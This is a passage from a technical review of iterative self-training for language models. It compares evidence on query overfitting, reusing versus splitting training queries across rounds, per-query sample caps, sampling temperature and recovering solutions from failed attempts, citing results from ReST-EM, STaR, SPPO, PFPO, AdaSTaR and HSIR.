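Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used the same MATH training set as ReST-EM but trained a Qwen2.5-Math model online for 20 passes. For the first five, accuracy rose on both the training problems and MATH-500. Over the next 15, the model overfit to its training queries: training accuracy climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder test sets, average accuracy in a single attempt (pass@1) barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)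 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In the same run, queries that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% of the training weight to 64%, so the model had little to learn from the later samples.

Other results fall between these two. Baroian and Berger stored queries of medium difficulty and reused each up to 15 times, with at least ten steps between uses. With Llama and Qwen3 models, accuracy rose faster at first but leveled off sooner, and in two of the three experiments ordinary training later scored about 2 points higher. They suspect overfitting to a small number of queries, but ran each setting only once. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. Late in a run of about 13 passes, its reward on validation problems showed signs of overfitting.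 A strict checker does not rule out overfitting, since a model can memorize a whole program just as it can memorize a final answer.

There is also a case for returning to old queries. *RLoop* (2025) describes reinforcement-learning runs in which the model kept learning to solve new validation problems while losing the ability to solve others, until the losses eventually matched the gains. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, reduced such losses by periodically testing the model on queries it had mastered and training again on those it now failed. This raised average accuracy by 3.8 points over GRPO on eight tests that combine images and text. Using unseen queries in every round to avoid overfitting therefore has a drawback, because the model never retrains on queries it has forgotten how to solve.

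### Why online training may tolerate more repetition

Most of the favorable evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, which differs from a filtered loop in several ways that could limit the harm.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote new solutions at every step. It produced about 1.4 million solutions to one problem before it clearly overfitted, and it trained on each only briefly. A filtered loop may instead train for several passes on the same ten solutions to a query, so it can memorize their exact wording. This memorization is not always harmful. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trained for 16 passes on a small set of long worked solutions reproduced them almost perfectly. Its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, yet its accuracy on reasoning tests kept improving. For the same number of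 updates, many passes over 200 solutions beat one pass over a larger set. But the model was fine-tuned in a single stage and did not write the next training set, so memorized answers could not weaken the filter in a later round.

Online methods also learn from wrong answers, which a filtered loop deletes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained only on correct answers improved on pass@1 but got worse on pass@k at large k, as their answers became less varied. Models trained only to make wrong answers less likely improved at every k up to 256. A loop such as ReST-EM resembles training only on correct answers.

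Mastered queries also rarely affect training in GRPO, because a group contributes nothing when all its answers are correct. If a model solves a query 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a mistake. In the filtered loop, by contrast, the same query supplies its full quota of ten solutions in every round, so the queries the model is most likely to have memorized have the greatest weight.

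The model in the single-query experiment could keep learning after it had mastered its only query because it still made occasional mistakes. Wang and colleagues had added a reward for varied output, which led to these mistakes. At 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups in each step would contain one. Their version of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so one wrong answer among eight has an advantage of about −2.6, and each correct answer has about +0.4. Late training therefore concentrated on rare errors. Without the reward for variety, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

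That reward may be another relevant difference, since a plain filtered loop has nothing that encourages variety. But the experiments change the model, the training method and the queries together, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Tan and colleagues' figure of 25 repetitions therefore doesn't establish a safe limit for a loop that fine-tunes only on correct answers.

### Telling query overfitting from other failures

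When a model does well in training but disappoints elsewhere, it may have overfitted its training queries, or the filter may be accepting bad solutions. Test results can also be misleading if the model saw the test problems before or during training, which is called *test-set contamination*. The table shows what each problem typically looks like.

| Test | Query overfitting | Test-set contamination | Flawed filter |
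|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written problems | Accuracy is below that on the training queries | Accuracy is below that on the published test | Accuracy looks good under the same filter |
| First part of a published test problem | The model cannot complete it | The model completes it and often gives the answer | The model cannot complete it |
| Stricter check of solutions marked correct | Most of the bad reasoning is on training queries | Most of the bad reasoning is on the published test | Bad reasoning is common on old and new problems alike |

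Contamination can hide query overfitting. If the model has memorized the test problems, its test accuracy is too high and the train-test gap looks smaller than it is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested for contamination by giving models only part of a test problem. Qwen3-8B could often complete MATH-500 problems, and did so more often when it was given more of the text. It also improved substantially on several mathematics tests after training that rewarded incorrect answers. Llama and OLMo models did neither. A higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen model, as in several of the experiments above, is therefore poor evidence that a loop has taught it to reason.

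People evaluating another developer's model may not know which queries it trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) offers a test that needs only the model's answers. Reinforcement learning makes a model's repeated answers to a training query more alike, while its answers to unseen queries stay varied. The test samples several answers to each query and counts the edits needed to turn each one into the answers most similar to it. Unusually similar answers to a published test problem would suggest that the problem was in the training set. They don't show that the training did harm, since a model may also give similar answers to a query because it has learned to solve it well.

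Someone may have to read the solutions to discover that a filter is flawed. For *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2024), researchers read 20 solutions marked correct from each of three versions of a model, the original and two self-trained ones. They found five common kinds of flaw, including missing steps that made the calculation impossible to follow. Twenty solutions are enough to reveal a frequent problem, though too few to measure its rate precisely. Taking half the sample from training queries and half from new ones helps distinguish a flawed filter from memorized answers. Changing the numbers in a training query should also reveal memorization, because a model that has memorized the answer will tend to repeat it.

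## Giving each round queries it has not seen

If every round samples only from queries the model has never trained on, the model cannot recall the answers and has to work them out, so checking them tests its reasoning rather than its memory. The model may still memorize answers to the queries it trains on within a round, but those answers never enter a later batch because the loop does not return to the same queries.

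### Where each round's queries come from

The strictest design divides the queries into separate portions before training and uses one per round. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did this with UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts from varied sources. Its method, SPPO, ran for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts in each. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and worst for training. Wu and colleagues say they split the data to avoid overfitting, and they copied the split from an earlier model by the company Snorkel.

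They did not test whether the precaution was necessary. Each round kept the model saved after one pass over its 20,000 prompts, so no prompt got more than one pass. Reusing all 60,000 in every round would have meant three passes. In online training, Tan and colleagues found no significant loss of performance with up to 25 passes.

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, used three different schedules. Their method, PFPO, trains with DPO and takes its pseudo-labels first from GPT-4o and then from majority votes among the model's own samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, they divided about 790,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection into five parts and used a new part of about 160,000 in each round. They did this to limit policy shift, because using all the problems in one DPO round would make it harder to keep the model close to the version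 that wrote the samples. The unseen queries in each round were a side effect of using smaller batches.

For a second model, Mathstral-7B, Jiao and colleagues used a much smaller set, MathScale, and reused all 300,000 of its problems in every round. They had too few programming problems to split between rounds, so they mixed old ones with new ones. They started with about 5,000 problems from APPS, then added about 9,000 from a second dataset in the next round and about 6,400 from a third in the last. The latest model wrote new solutions to all of them so that the samples would come from a recent model.

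Another option is to draw queries at random from a large pool. For its addition task, STaR drew 10,000 problems per round from a pool of 50,000. On average, 20% of the second draw had already appeared in the first. By the start of round n, the loop has used a share of the pool equal to

1 − 0.8ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 59% by round 5 and 96% by round 16. A random redraw therefore delays repetition without preventing it.

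A loop can return to old queries and still train on new answers. Baroian and Berger stored only the queries, and the latest model answered them again each time. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) tested whether old answers are also safe to reuse in on-policy distillation. With a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters, four passes over each batch gave an average score of 38.9 after 68 updates. Using a new batch for every update gave 38.5 after 67 updates and took more than twice as long. Reuse did no harm there, but the paper warns against assuming that a method can train repeatedly on old outputs just because it needs few distinct queries.

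### Gains with new and reused queries

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the same queries in every round. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, using DPO plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct solution. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions per round to each of about 7,500 training problems. The table compares their results with those of the loops above. It gives accuracy for MATH and GSM8K, and length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval.

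| Method and test | Queries | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO, GSM8K | Reused | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | – |
| Iterative RPO, MATH | Reused | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – | – |
| PFPO with Mathstral, MATH | Reused | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | – | – |
| PFPO with Llama, MATH | New | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
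| SPPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | New | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | – | – |
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | New | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | – | – |
| IPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | New | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | – | – |

When every round reused the same queries, the gains on GSM8K fell from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign of an upper limit, especially since the set of queries was fixed. But SPPO, which used new queries each round, also gained less over time, with 7.7 points in its first round and 1.6 in its third, so diminishing returns alone are not evidence that reuse is the problem.

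In PFPO, Llama kept improving for five rounds on new queries, while Mathstral stopped improving after two on reused ones. The runs also differ in the model, the source of the queries and the number of queries per round, and Mathstral started 11.7 points higher, so they don't isolate the effect of new queries. Llama's later gains were only 0.4 points per round, less than the standard error of about 0.7 points on MATH, although its total gain of 2.8 points is harder to attribute to chance.

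Jiao and colleagues also state that repeated training on a fixed set of queries leads to overfitting. Their evidence is that pseudo-label quality stopped improving, after which the model could not collect more correct solutions. That would explain why a loop stalls, but they did not report a growing train-test gap, so it does not show query overfitting in that sense.

The last two rows of the table show that new queries do not guarantee steady progress. Wu and colleagues ran DPO and a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), in the same setting as SPPO, and both ended below their first-round scores. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 23% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. DPO's decline could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain IPO's decline of 3.7 points.

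The loss function is the main difference from SPPO. For each response y, SPPO trains the model toward

log [ p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x) ] = η · (P − 1/2),

where P is the response's estimated chance of beating one from the old model and η sets the size of the change. Responses that win more than half the time become more probable, and the rest become less probable. DPO and IPO train only the difference between two responses, which can grow even when the better response does not become more probable. Fresh queries do nothing to correct this, nor do they correct errors in PairRM's scores.

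### Three rounds on 7,500 queries

Suppose a developer has 7,500 queries and wants to run three rounds with ReST-EM's settings for MATH, 32 samples per query and at most ten accepted solutions. The developer can use every query in every round or split them into three portions of 2,500, one for each round. Splitting cuts the sampling to a third, so the developer could draw 96 samples per query and still generate the same total number of samples.

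| | All 7,500 every round | New 2,500, 32 samples each | New 2,500, 96 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per round | 240,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
| Samples over three rounds | 720,000 | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| Maximum solutions kept per round | 75,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Rounds in which each query appears | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the same number of samples per query, splitting the queries across rounds is worse for hard queries because only one version of the model attempts each of them. Suppose the model solves a query 1% of the time in round 1, 3% in round 2 and 5% in round 3. A loop that reuses the query and draws 32 samples in each round has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct solution. With a split, all 96 samples are drawn in one round, and the chance is 62% if that is round 1, 95% if it is round 2 and 99% if it is round 3, or 85% on average. A developer could reduce this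 loss by moving unsolved queries into the next portion. The model has not been trained on any accepted answers to these queries, so it has had less to memorize.

The split also affects the choice between restarting from the base model and continuing from the latest one. If the developer restarts and trains only on the newest batch, the final model learns directly from just 2,500 queries, and the other 5,000 affect it only through the models that generated the later batches. The developer can avoid this by continuing from the latest model, as SPPO and PFPO do, or by restarting and training on the accepted samples from all portions so far.

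In ReST-EM's single-round runs on smaller sets of MATH queries, training on 1,000 queries gave a significant gain, and the gain generally grew with more queries, apart from a slight dip between 2,000 and 4,000. A first round on 2,500 queries should therefore capture much of the available gain. The experiment does not show whether rounds on a second and third portion would add as much as two more rounds on the full set.

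Splitting the queries across rounds is likely to do more harm on smaller datasets, which are also the most prone to overfitting. The APPS set on which ReST-EM got worse in its second round has 2,342 queries, so each of three rounds would get about 780.

### Each new portion as a held-out test

Splitting the queries also gives the developer a test with little extra work. The model has not trained on any query in the second portion before round 2, so its accuracy there is a held-out result. The loop samples answers to those queries anyway, so the developer only needs to record the share that are correct before filtering. If every round uses the full set, accuracy on the new batch is training accuracy from round 2 onward.

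For the train-test gap, the developer also needs the new model's accuracy on the portion it has just trained on. The existing samples won't do, because the previous model wrote them, but one new answer per query is enough. The gap after round t is then

(accuracy of model t on portion t) − (accuracy of model t on portion t + 1).

For example, the starting model might solve 40% of each portion. After round 1, the new model solves 60% of the first portion and 48% of the second, so it improved by 8 points on unseen queries and the train-test gap is 12 points. If each portion has 2,500 queries and the model answers each query once, the standard error is about 1 point for each score and about 1.4 points for the gap, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

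Each portion works as a test only until the model is trained on it. No unseen portion remains after the last round, so the developer has to reserve a fourth to test the final model. The portions also come from the same source, so they do not show whether the model has improved on other kinds of queries.

A loop that reuses all its queries needs a held-out set from the start. Pang and colleagues set aside 1,000 GSM8K training problems to choose the number of training steps, then retrained the model with those problems included. Wu and colleagues chose their settings by the win rate on a held-out part of UltraFeedback, as judged by PairRM. Because PairRM had also selected the training responses, this test could reveal overfitting to the training queries but not whether the model was exploiting PairRM's errors.

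### Near-copies, difficulty and supply

Two portions with no query in common can still overlap if they contain near-copies, such as word problems that differ only in the names. In STaR's addition pool, an extreme case, 50,000 problems spread evenly over five lengths include about 10,000 one-digit sums, but only 100 different one-digit sums exist. Even a strict split of that pool would have repeated the same sums in every round.

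Near-copies also inflate accuracy on the held-out test. If 10% of a new portion closely matches earlier queries and the model solves 95% of those but only 45% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 50%. The developer can prevent this by grouping similar queries before the split and keeping each group in one portion. A search for identical text will miss copies with changed names or numbers, so the developer should compare the problems' structure as well as their wording.

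Queries that are new to the loop may still be familiar to the model from earlier training. Jiao and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried NuminaMath with Mathstral, which had already been trained on that collection, so they used MathScale instead.

Portions can also differ in difficulty. If the third portion is easier than the second, accuracy will rise even if the model learned nothing. To prevent this, the developer can run the starting model on every query and give each portion the same mix of success rates. The mix also affects how much the model learns. In ReST-EM, the largest gains were on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

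The order of the portions may matter when their labels differ in quality. Jiao and colleagues trained Mathstral first on MathScale problems with GPT-4o's answers and then on other MathScale problems with the model's own majority-vote answers. It scored 67.8% on MATH, compared with 65.2% when the order was reversed. They conclude that the best data should come first, though this depends on the two sets being about equally difficult.

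A loop can run out of useful queries even when it reuses them. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where each training pair needs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. As the model improved, it gave too few wrong answers to many questions. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they had raised the sampling temperature for the third round, partly to get more wrong answers. Jiao and colleagues also describe easy queries that stop producing wrong answers, and add that the hardest queries never produce a correct one. They suggest using new problems in each round, because some will be moderately difficult for the current model.

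Giving each round new queries requires a large supply of them. STaR took 36 rounds to reach its GSM8K result without hints, and splitting the 7,473 training problems over 36 rounds would leave about 208 per round. At GPT-J's starting accuracy of 3.1%, the first round would produce about six correct solutions. Splitting the queries is practical for a few rounds or a very large dataset. Jiao and colleagues did not try it for programming because good problems were too scarce.

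### Queries written by a model

When the supply of unseen queries runs out, a model can write more. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that starts with Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on a seed set of examples. In each later round, the latest model produces new training data, judges its own responses, and is then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. According to Pang and colleagues, the loop creates a new set of queries in every round to explore more of the possible inputs.

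The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over three versions of the model. The average response also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain. No comparison run used fixed queries, so the effect of using new queries is unknown.

A stronger model can also write the queries. Jiao and colleagues created about 800,000 MathScale problems with help from GPT-4o, which also wrote solutions to 500,000 of them. Training Mathstral on pairs labeled with GPT-4o's answers raised its MATH score from 61.4% to 66.7%. However, much of the new information in this approach comes from the stronger model, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can keep improving on queries it writes itself.

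New queries are difficult to use mainly because they have no answer key. For programming problems, Jiao and colleagues had a model write test inputs and, for each input, took the most common output among many sampled programs as the right one. They checked these test cases against correct programs from APPS and found that 62.7% were right in the first round and 66.8% in each of the next two. Of the cases based on GPT-4o's programs, 82.4% were right.

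Those figures come from existing problems of fixed difficulty. If a query writer aims for problems that the current model often fails, the problems get harder as the model improves, and majority votes are less reliable on hard problems. Jiao and colleagues found that a label was trustworthy when most of the programs agreed, but that agreement distinguished right labels from wrong ones less clearly on harder problems. A developer who relies on model-written queries should check a sample of each round's labels against answers from a trusted source, because the labels can become less accurate even as the model agrees with them more.

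### Split and reused queries at equal compute

No published experiment appears to compare splitting the queries across rounds with reusing them all in every round, in a filtered loop with the same queries and the same total sampling and training. A simple test could use 7,500 queries and 240,000 samples in total. One version would draw 32 samples per query from a new portion of the queries in each round, and the other would draw about 11 per query from the full set in every round. Both would keep the same number of solutions and train for the same number of updates, and the resulting models would be compared on a separate test set.

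*SELF* (2023) compares splitting the queries across rounds with using them all in a single round, but not with reusing the same queries in every round. Training for three rounds, each on a new third of the queries, gave a score of 29.6%, while one round on all the queries gave 28.4%. When the models also revised their answers, the scores were 31.3% and 30.6%. In the split version, an improved model wrote the later solutions, which could explain the difference.

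Pang and colleagues' results suggest that sampling from the updated model can help even when the queries stay the same. A second round on the same GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while a single round with twice as many training pairs reached only 74.8%. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), extra passes over the first round's data brought no significant gain. Both results support drawing new samples from the updated model, but neither shows that the queries have to be new.

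Tan and colleagues' study of online reinforcement learning is the closest comparison at equal total training. If the fixed total in each run matched their full set of just over 50,000 problems, 25 repetitions meant about 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repetitions about 500. In that case, 2,000 problems used 25 times did about as well as 50,000 used once, and clear overfitting appeared only with 500 problems used 100 times.

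On this evidence, using unseen queries in each round is a reasonable precaution for a developer with a large supply, mainly because it takes little extra effort and provides a fresh test every round. A developer with only a few thousand queries who splits them between rounds loses repeated attempts at the hard ones, and nobody seems to have measured the benefit of splitting in a filtered loop. Reserving several hundred queries as a permanent test set and reusing the rest would at least let that developer see when overfitting begins.

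## Choosing which samples to train on

After filtering the samples, the developer has to decide how many of the accepted ones to keep for each query. Keeping them all fills the training set with solutions to easy queries. If the model draws 32 samples per query, a query it solves 90% of the time yields about 29 accepted solutions on average. A query it solves 5% of the time yields an average of 1.6, and has a 19% chance of yielding none.

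### Why easy queries take over

The table shows how many solutions to these two queries would remain, on average, under ReST-EM's cap of ten per query and under other caps.

| Cap per query | Solutions to the easy query | Solutions to the hard query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A smaller cap evens out the training set further but discards correct solutions that may use different methods. Singh and colleagues found that full ReST-EM beat training on a single model-written solution to each query. However, full ReST-EM also ran for three rounds instead of one, so the extra solutions may explain only part of the difference.

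A cap removes solutions to easy queries without adding any to hard ones. The model would need about 200 samples to collect ten solutions to the harder query, compared with 11 for the easier one. Even a strong model can fail to solve some queries. When Zhong and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model draw ten samples for each of about 8,300 medical exam questions, it produced no correct solution for more than 500 of them.

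The imbalance also builds up over rounds. In a run of STaR on science questions, Koh and colleagues counted how often each query appeared in the training data over the first ten rounds. The hardest queries appeared once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the queries in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in theirs.

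### Hard queries let in more bad reasoning

Giving hard queries more weight tends to raise the share of false positives in the training data, and so does a cap. This follows from the earlier formula for lucky guesses. On a five-option question, a guess is right 20% of the time. If the model reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts, about 2% of the accepted solutions are lucky guesses, but if it reasons soundly on only 5%, about 79% are. For a numerical answer that a guess gets right 1% of the time, the shares are about 0.1% and 16%.

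Koh and colleagues saw this effect when they built AdaSTaR, a version of STaR that chooses which queries to attempt. AdaSTaR keeps the queries in a queue, starting with those the model has gone longest without attempting. Ties go to the query with the lowest success rate on its last attempt. The model works down the queue until it has enough accepted solutions for the round. Choosing queries this way takes almost no extra computation, because the loop already records which samples pass.

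Used alone, the queue made the training data worse. GPT-4o checked random sets of 100 accepted solutions and found 9% more false positives than in the ordinary loop, averaged over four datasets. Koh and colleagues therefore added a rule that brings back easier queries while the model is weak. If a fraction α of the round's answers is correct, only the highest-priority fraction α² of the attempted queries moves to the back of the queue. The rest keep their places and come up again in the next round. For example, a quarter of the attempted queries move to the back at 50% accuracy, and about four-fifths do at 90%.

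The table compares the two versions with STaR, using a 3-billion-parameter model on each test. All three runs continue from the latest model. The last column is the standard deviation of how often each query appeared in training, averaged over the six datasets.

| Method | CLadder | Average of the other five tests | Spread of training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 94.2% | 72.2% | 1.72 |
| Queue alone | 52.4% | 71.5% | 1.44 |
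| AdaSTaR | 95.6% | 74.2% | 1.45 |

The queue alone lowered the six-test average from 75.9% to 68.3%, which Koh and colleagues call a sharp decline. Almost all of the decline came from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect; on the other five tests, the loss was 0.7 points. Most of the methods they ran on CLadder ended near either 53%, which is close to guessing, or 94%, so a run there seems to either succeed or fail outright. Failure may be more likely because yes-or-no questions are easy to guess right, but one failed run is weak evidence that the queue needs the extra rule.

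AdaSTaR scored best on all six tests, with a tie on GSM8K, and used on average 58.6% less training compute than the most accurate alternative. Its lead over ReST-EM is harder to interpret because ReST-EM restarts from the original model. In these experiments, continuing instead of restarting raised plain STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%, with no change in how the loop chose queries.

### The disagreement over temperature

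A developer can also look for solutions to hard queries by drawing more samples at a higher temperature. Zelikman and colleagues tried this as an alternative to rationalization. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than STaR without rationalization, because more samples reached the right answer through bad reasoning. On addition problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Drawing ten samples also took about ten times as long as drawing one.

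ReST-EM used a temperature of 0.7 and improved on both mathematics and programming. Later loops have succeeded at 1.0. The two original experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- **Model.** GPT-J was much weaker than PaLM 2, so a larger share of its correct answers probably came from unsound reasoning.
- **Task.** Extra samples do more harm when answers are easy to guess. If the model can only guess, the chance that at least one of n samples passes is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, where g is the chance of guessing right. With ten samples, this is 89% for a CommonsenseQA question with five options, but only about 10% for a numerical answer with a g of 1%.
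- **Filter.** The unit tests in APPS run the whole program, so the filter checks the same text that the model learns to write. STaR checked only the final answer and trained on the rationale as well.
- **Sampling rule.** ReST-EM chose each token from the 40 most probable ones, which excludes the very unlikely tokens that can derail a solution.

Guessing does not explain the addition result, because a random guess rarely gives the right sum. GPT-J may have been able to answer very short sums without relying on its written steps. A higher temperature could then garble the steps while leaving the answer correct, and the filter would accept the sample.

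None of these runs changed one factor at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The results still suggest that a temperature of 0.7 is reasonable for a capable model on problems whose answers are hard to guess. With a weak model or multiple-choice questions, a developer should read some of the accepted rationales before raising the temperature.

### Adjusting the settings between rounds

The best temperature may also change during training. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model over nine rounds on MATH, with 32 samples per query at temperature 1.0. When the filter checked only the final answer, the variety of equations in the correct solutions fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions to a query rose at first and then declined.

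Solutions stayed more varied when they added a *process reward model*, which scores every step of a solution. They used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. They suspect that checking only the answers favors similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps selects a wider range of good solutions.

B-STaR resets the temperature and the reward threshold in every round. It first tries different combinations on a small subset of the training queries and rates each by whether it yields enough good solutions per query and by what share of the selected solutions is good. Selecting two solutions that are both correct gives clean data but very little of it. Selecting all 64 samples when 16 are correct gives more good solutions, but three-quarters of the training data is wrong. B-STaR then applies the combination with the best average rating to the full set of queries.

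Zeng and colleagues report that B-STaR beat loops with fixed settings in mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning. When Koh and colleagues ran it with a filter that checked only answers, it scored 67.8% on the science questions and 68.4% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.2% and 74.6% for STaR continuing from the latest model. With rewards of only 0 or 1, B-STaR can adjust only the temperature. Koh and colleagues caution that the version with a process reward model might do much better.

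### Recovering solutions from failed attempts

Zhong and colleagues' method, HSIR, recovers more solutions to hard queries from samples the filter has rejected. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then changes to a wrong one. HSIR searches each failed solution for a step that contains the known answer, cuts the text there, and has the model write its final answer up to five times. It adds the correct results to the training set. Because the model writes only the ending, this takes about a quarter of the time needed to generate full solutions.

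HSIR also removes repetitive solutions. It takes the model's internal representation of every token in a solution and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are small when the tokens carry similar information. The score is

S = Σ aᵤ · log λᵤ,

where λᵤ is an eigenvalue and aᵤ is a weight based on how much attention the model pays to the corresponding token. HSIR compares the scores of all correct solutions to the same query and drops any that fall more than half a standard deviation below the average.

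The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MedQA. The starting score is the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| HSIR | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

When Zhong and colleagues extended the runs to five rounds, STaR and ReST-EM eventually got worse, while HSIR kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. They suggest that the other two methods may have overfitted to easy samples, but without accuracy figures for the training queries, this remains a guess. The ReST-EM run also had less protection against such overfitting than the original method, because it drew only ten samples per query, so a cap of ten would not have removed any.

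HSIR's main advantage over ReST-EM in the first three rounds was that it improved faster. It nearly matched ReST-EM's third-round score after one round, but by the third round it led by only 1.1 points, less than the standard error of about 1.4 points on 1,273 test questions. The lead was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 68.7% to 65.3%. Averaged over three model sizes and two datasets, HSIR scored 71.3% and ReST-EM 69.7%. HSIR also used fewer training samples in the last round, 38,800 compared with 53,600.

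In single-round tests with the smallest model, recovering failed solutions added 2.8 points to ReST-EM's score on MedQA, and removing repetitive ones added 1.0. On GSM8K, the gains were 1.0 and 1.6 points. Some of this improvement may come from shorter answers, since the evaluation counted a response as wrong if it had no valid final answer, and long responses can hit the length limit before reaching one.

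The recovered solutions deserve some suspicion, especially on a test with four options, because a model that considers each option in turn will often name the right one by chance. Among the MedQA questions with no correct solution in ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one failed attempt that HSIR could cut in this way. In the paper's example, the shortened reasoning ends with the statement that "perhaps the answer is D" if the options don't include a certain drug, even though the text just before it identifies that drug as option C. D is correct, but the reasoning hardly supports it. HSIR's higher test scores suggest that such samples did more good than harm in these runs.

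### When selection makes the samples shorter

Choosing the best samples can also change the style of the model's answers in ways that reduce accuracy. In an early test, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on the shortest correct solution to each query. Its answers were shorter but less accurate than when it was trained on a randomly chosen correct solution.

A loop can develop a similar preference without any rule about length. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which Qwen3-8B reads a passage and writes training text about it, called a *self-edit*. They trained a copy of the model on each self-edit and tested the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They then fine-tuned the original model on the two best-performing self-edits per passage and repeated the process.

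Each round used 50 passages and 15 self-edits per passage. In two of the runs, the model used a fixed template to either rewrite the passage in several ways or list its implications. In the other two, the model wrote its own templates, with or without an archive of the best and worst earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on questions about 200 held-out passages.

| Template | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
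|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| List its implications | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Model-written, no archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model-written, with archive | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

Rewriting was the best template throughout, but its accuracy fell by 9.6 points over four rounds. Its accuracy on the training passages also fell, from 49.6% to 43.3%, so overfitting to the training queries cannot be the main explanation. Over the same period, the average self-edit shrank from 2,478 to 1,827 characters. The lists of implications grew from 2,263 to 3,200 characters, and their accuracy rose.

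Cheong and colleagues suggest that a long rewrite covers more facts but also has more chances to change one by mistake. Selection may therefore favor shorter, safer rewrites and gradually teach the model to leave facts out. A list of implications can grow with less risk, because adding a statement does not require rewording the rest.

Shorter rewrites cannot explain the whole decline. Most of the shortening happened in the first round, and between the third and fourth rounds the rewrites grew slightly while accuracy fell by another 2.9 points. Cheong and colleagues also used training settings tuned for an older model and left the original passage out of the training text, which may have made the loop less stable.

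The model-written templates lost variety as well. The run with an archive began badly because the model chose too high a learning rate, and it recovered once the archive listed such failures. By the last round, its five templates were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.81 at the start. None of its new templates beat the two human-written ones that the developers had placed in the archive, so the model was repeatedly shown the same two best examples and kept producing variations on them.

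## Whether errors shrink or grow from round to round

A filter that makes mistakes can still improve a model if it accepts correct samples more often than wrong ones. Suppose that a share p of the model's samples is correct, and that the filter accepts correct samples at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. The correct share of the accepted samples is then

p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b).

The pattern is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct samples per wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by a/b. If the next model reproduces the accepted mix, the next round multiplies them by a/b again.

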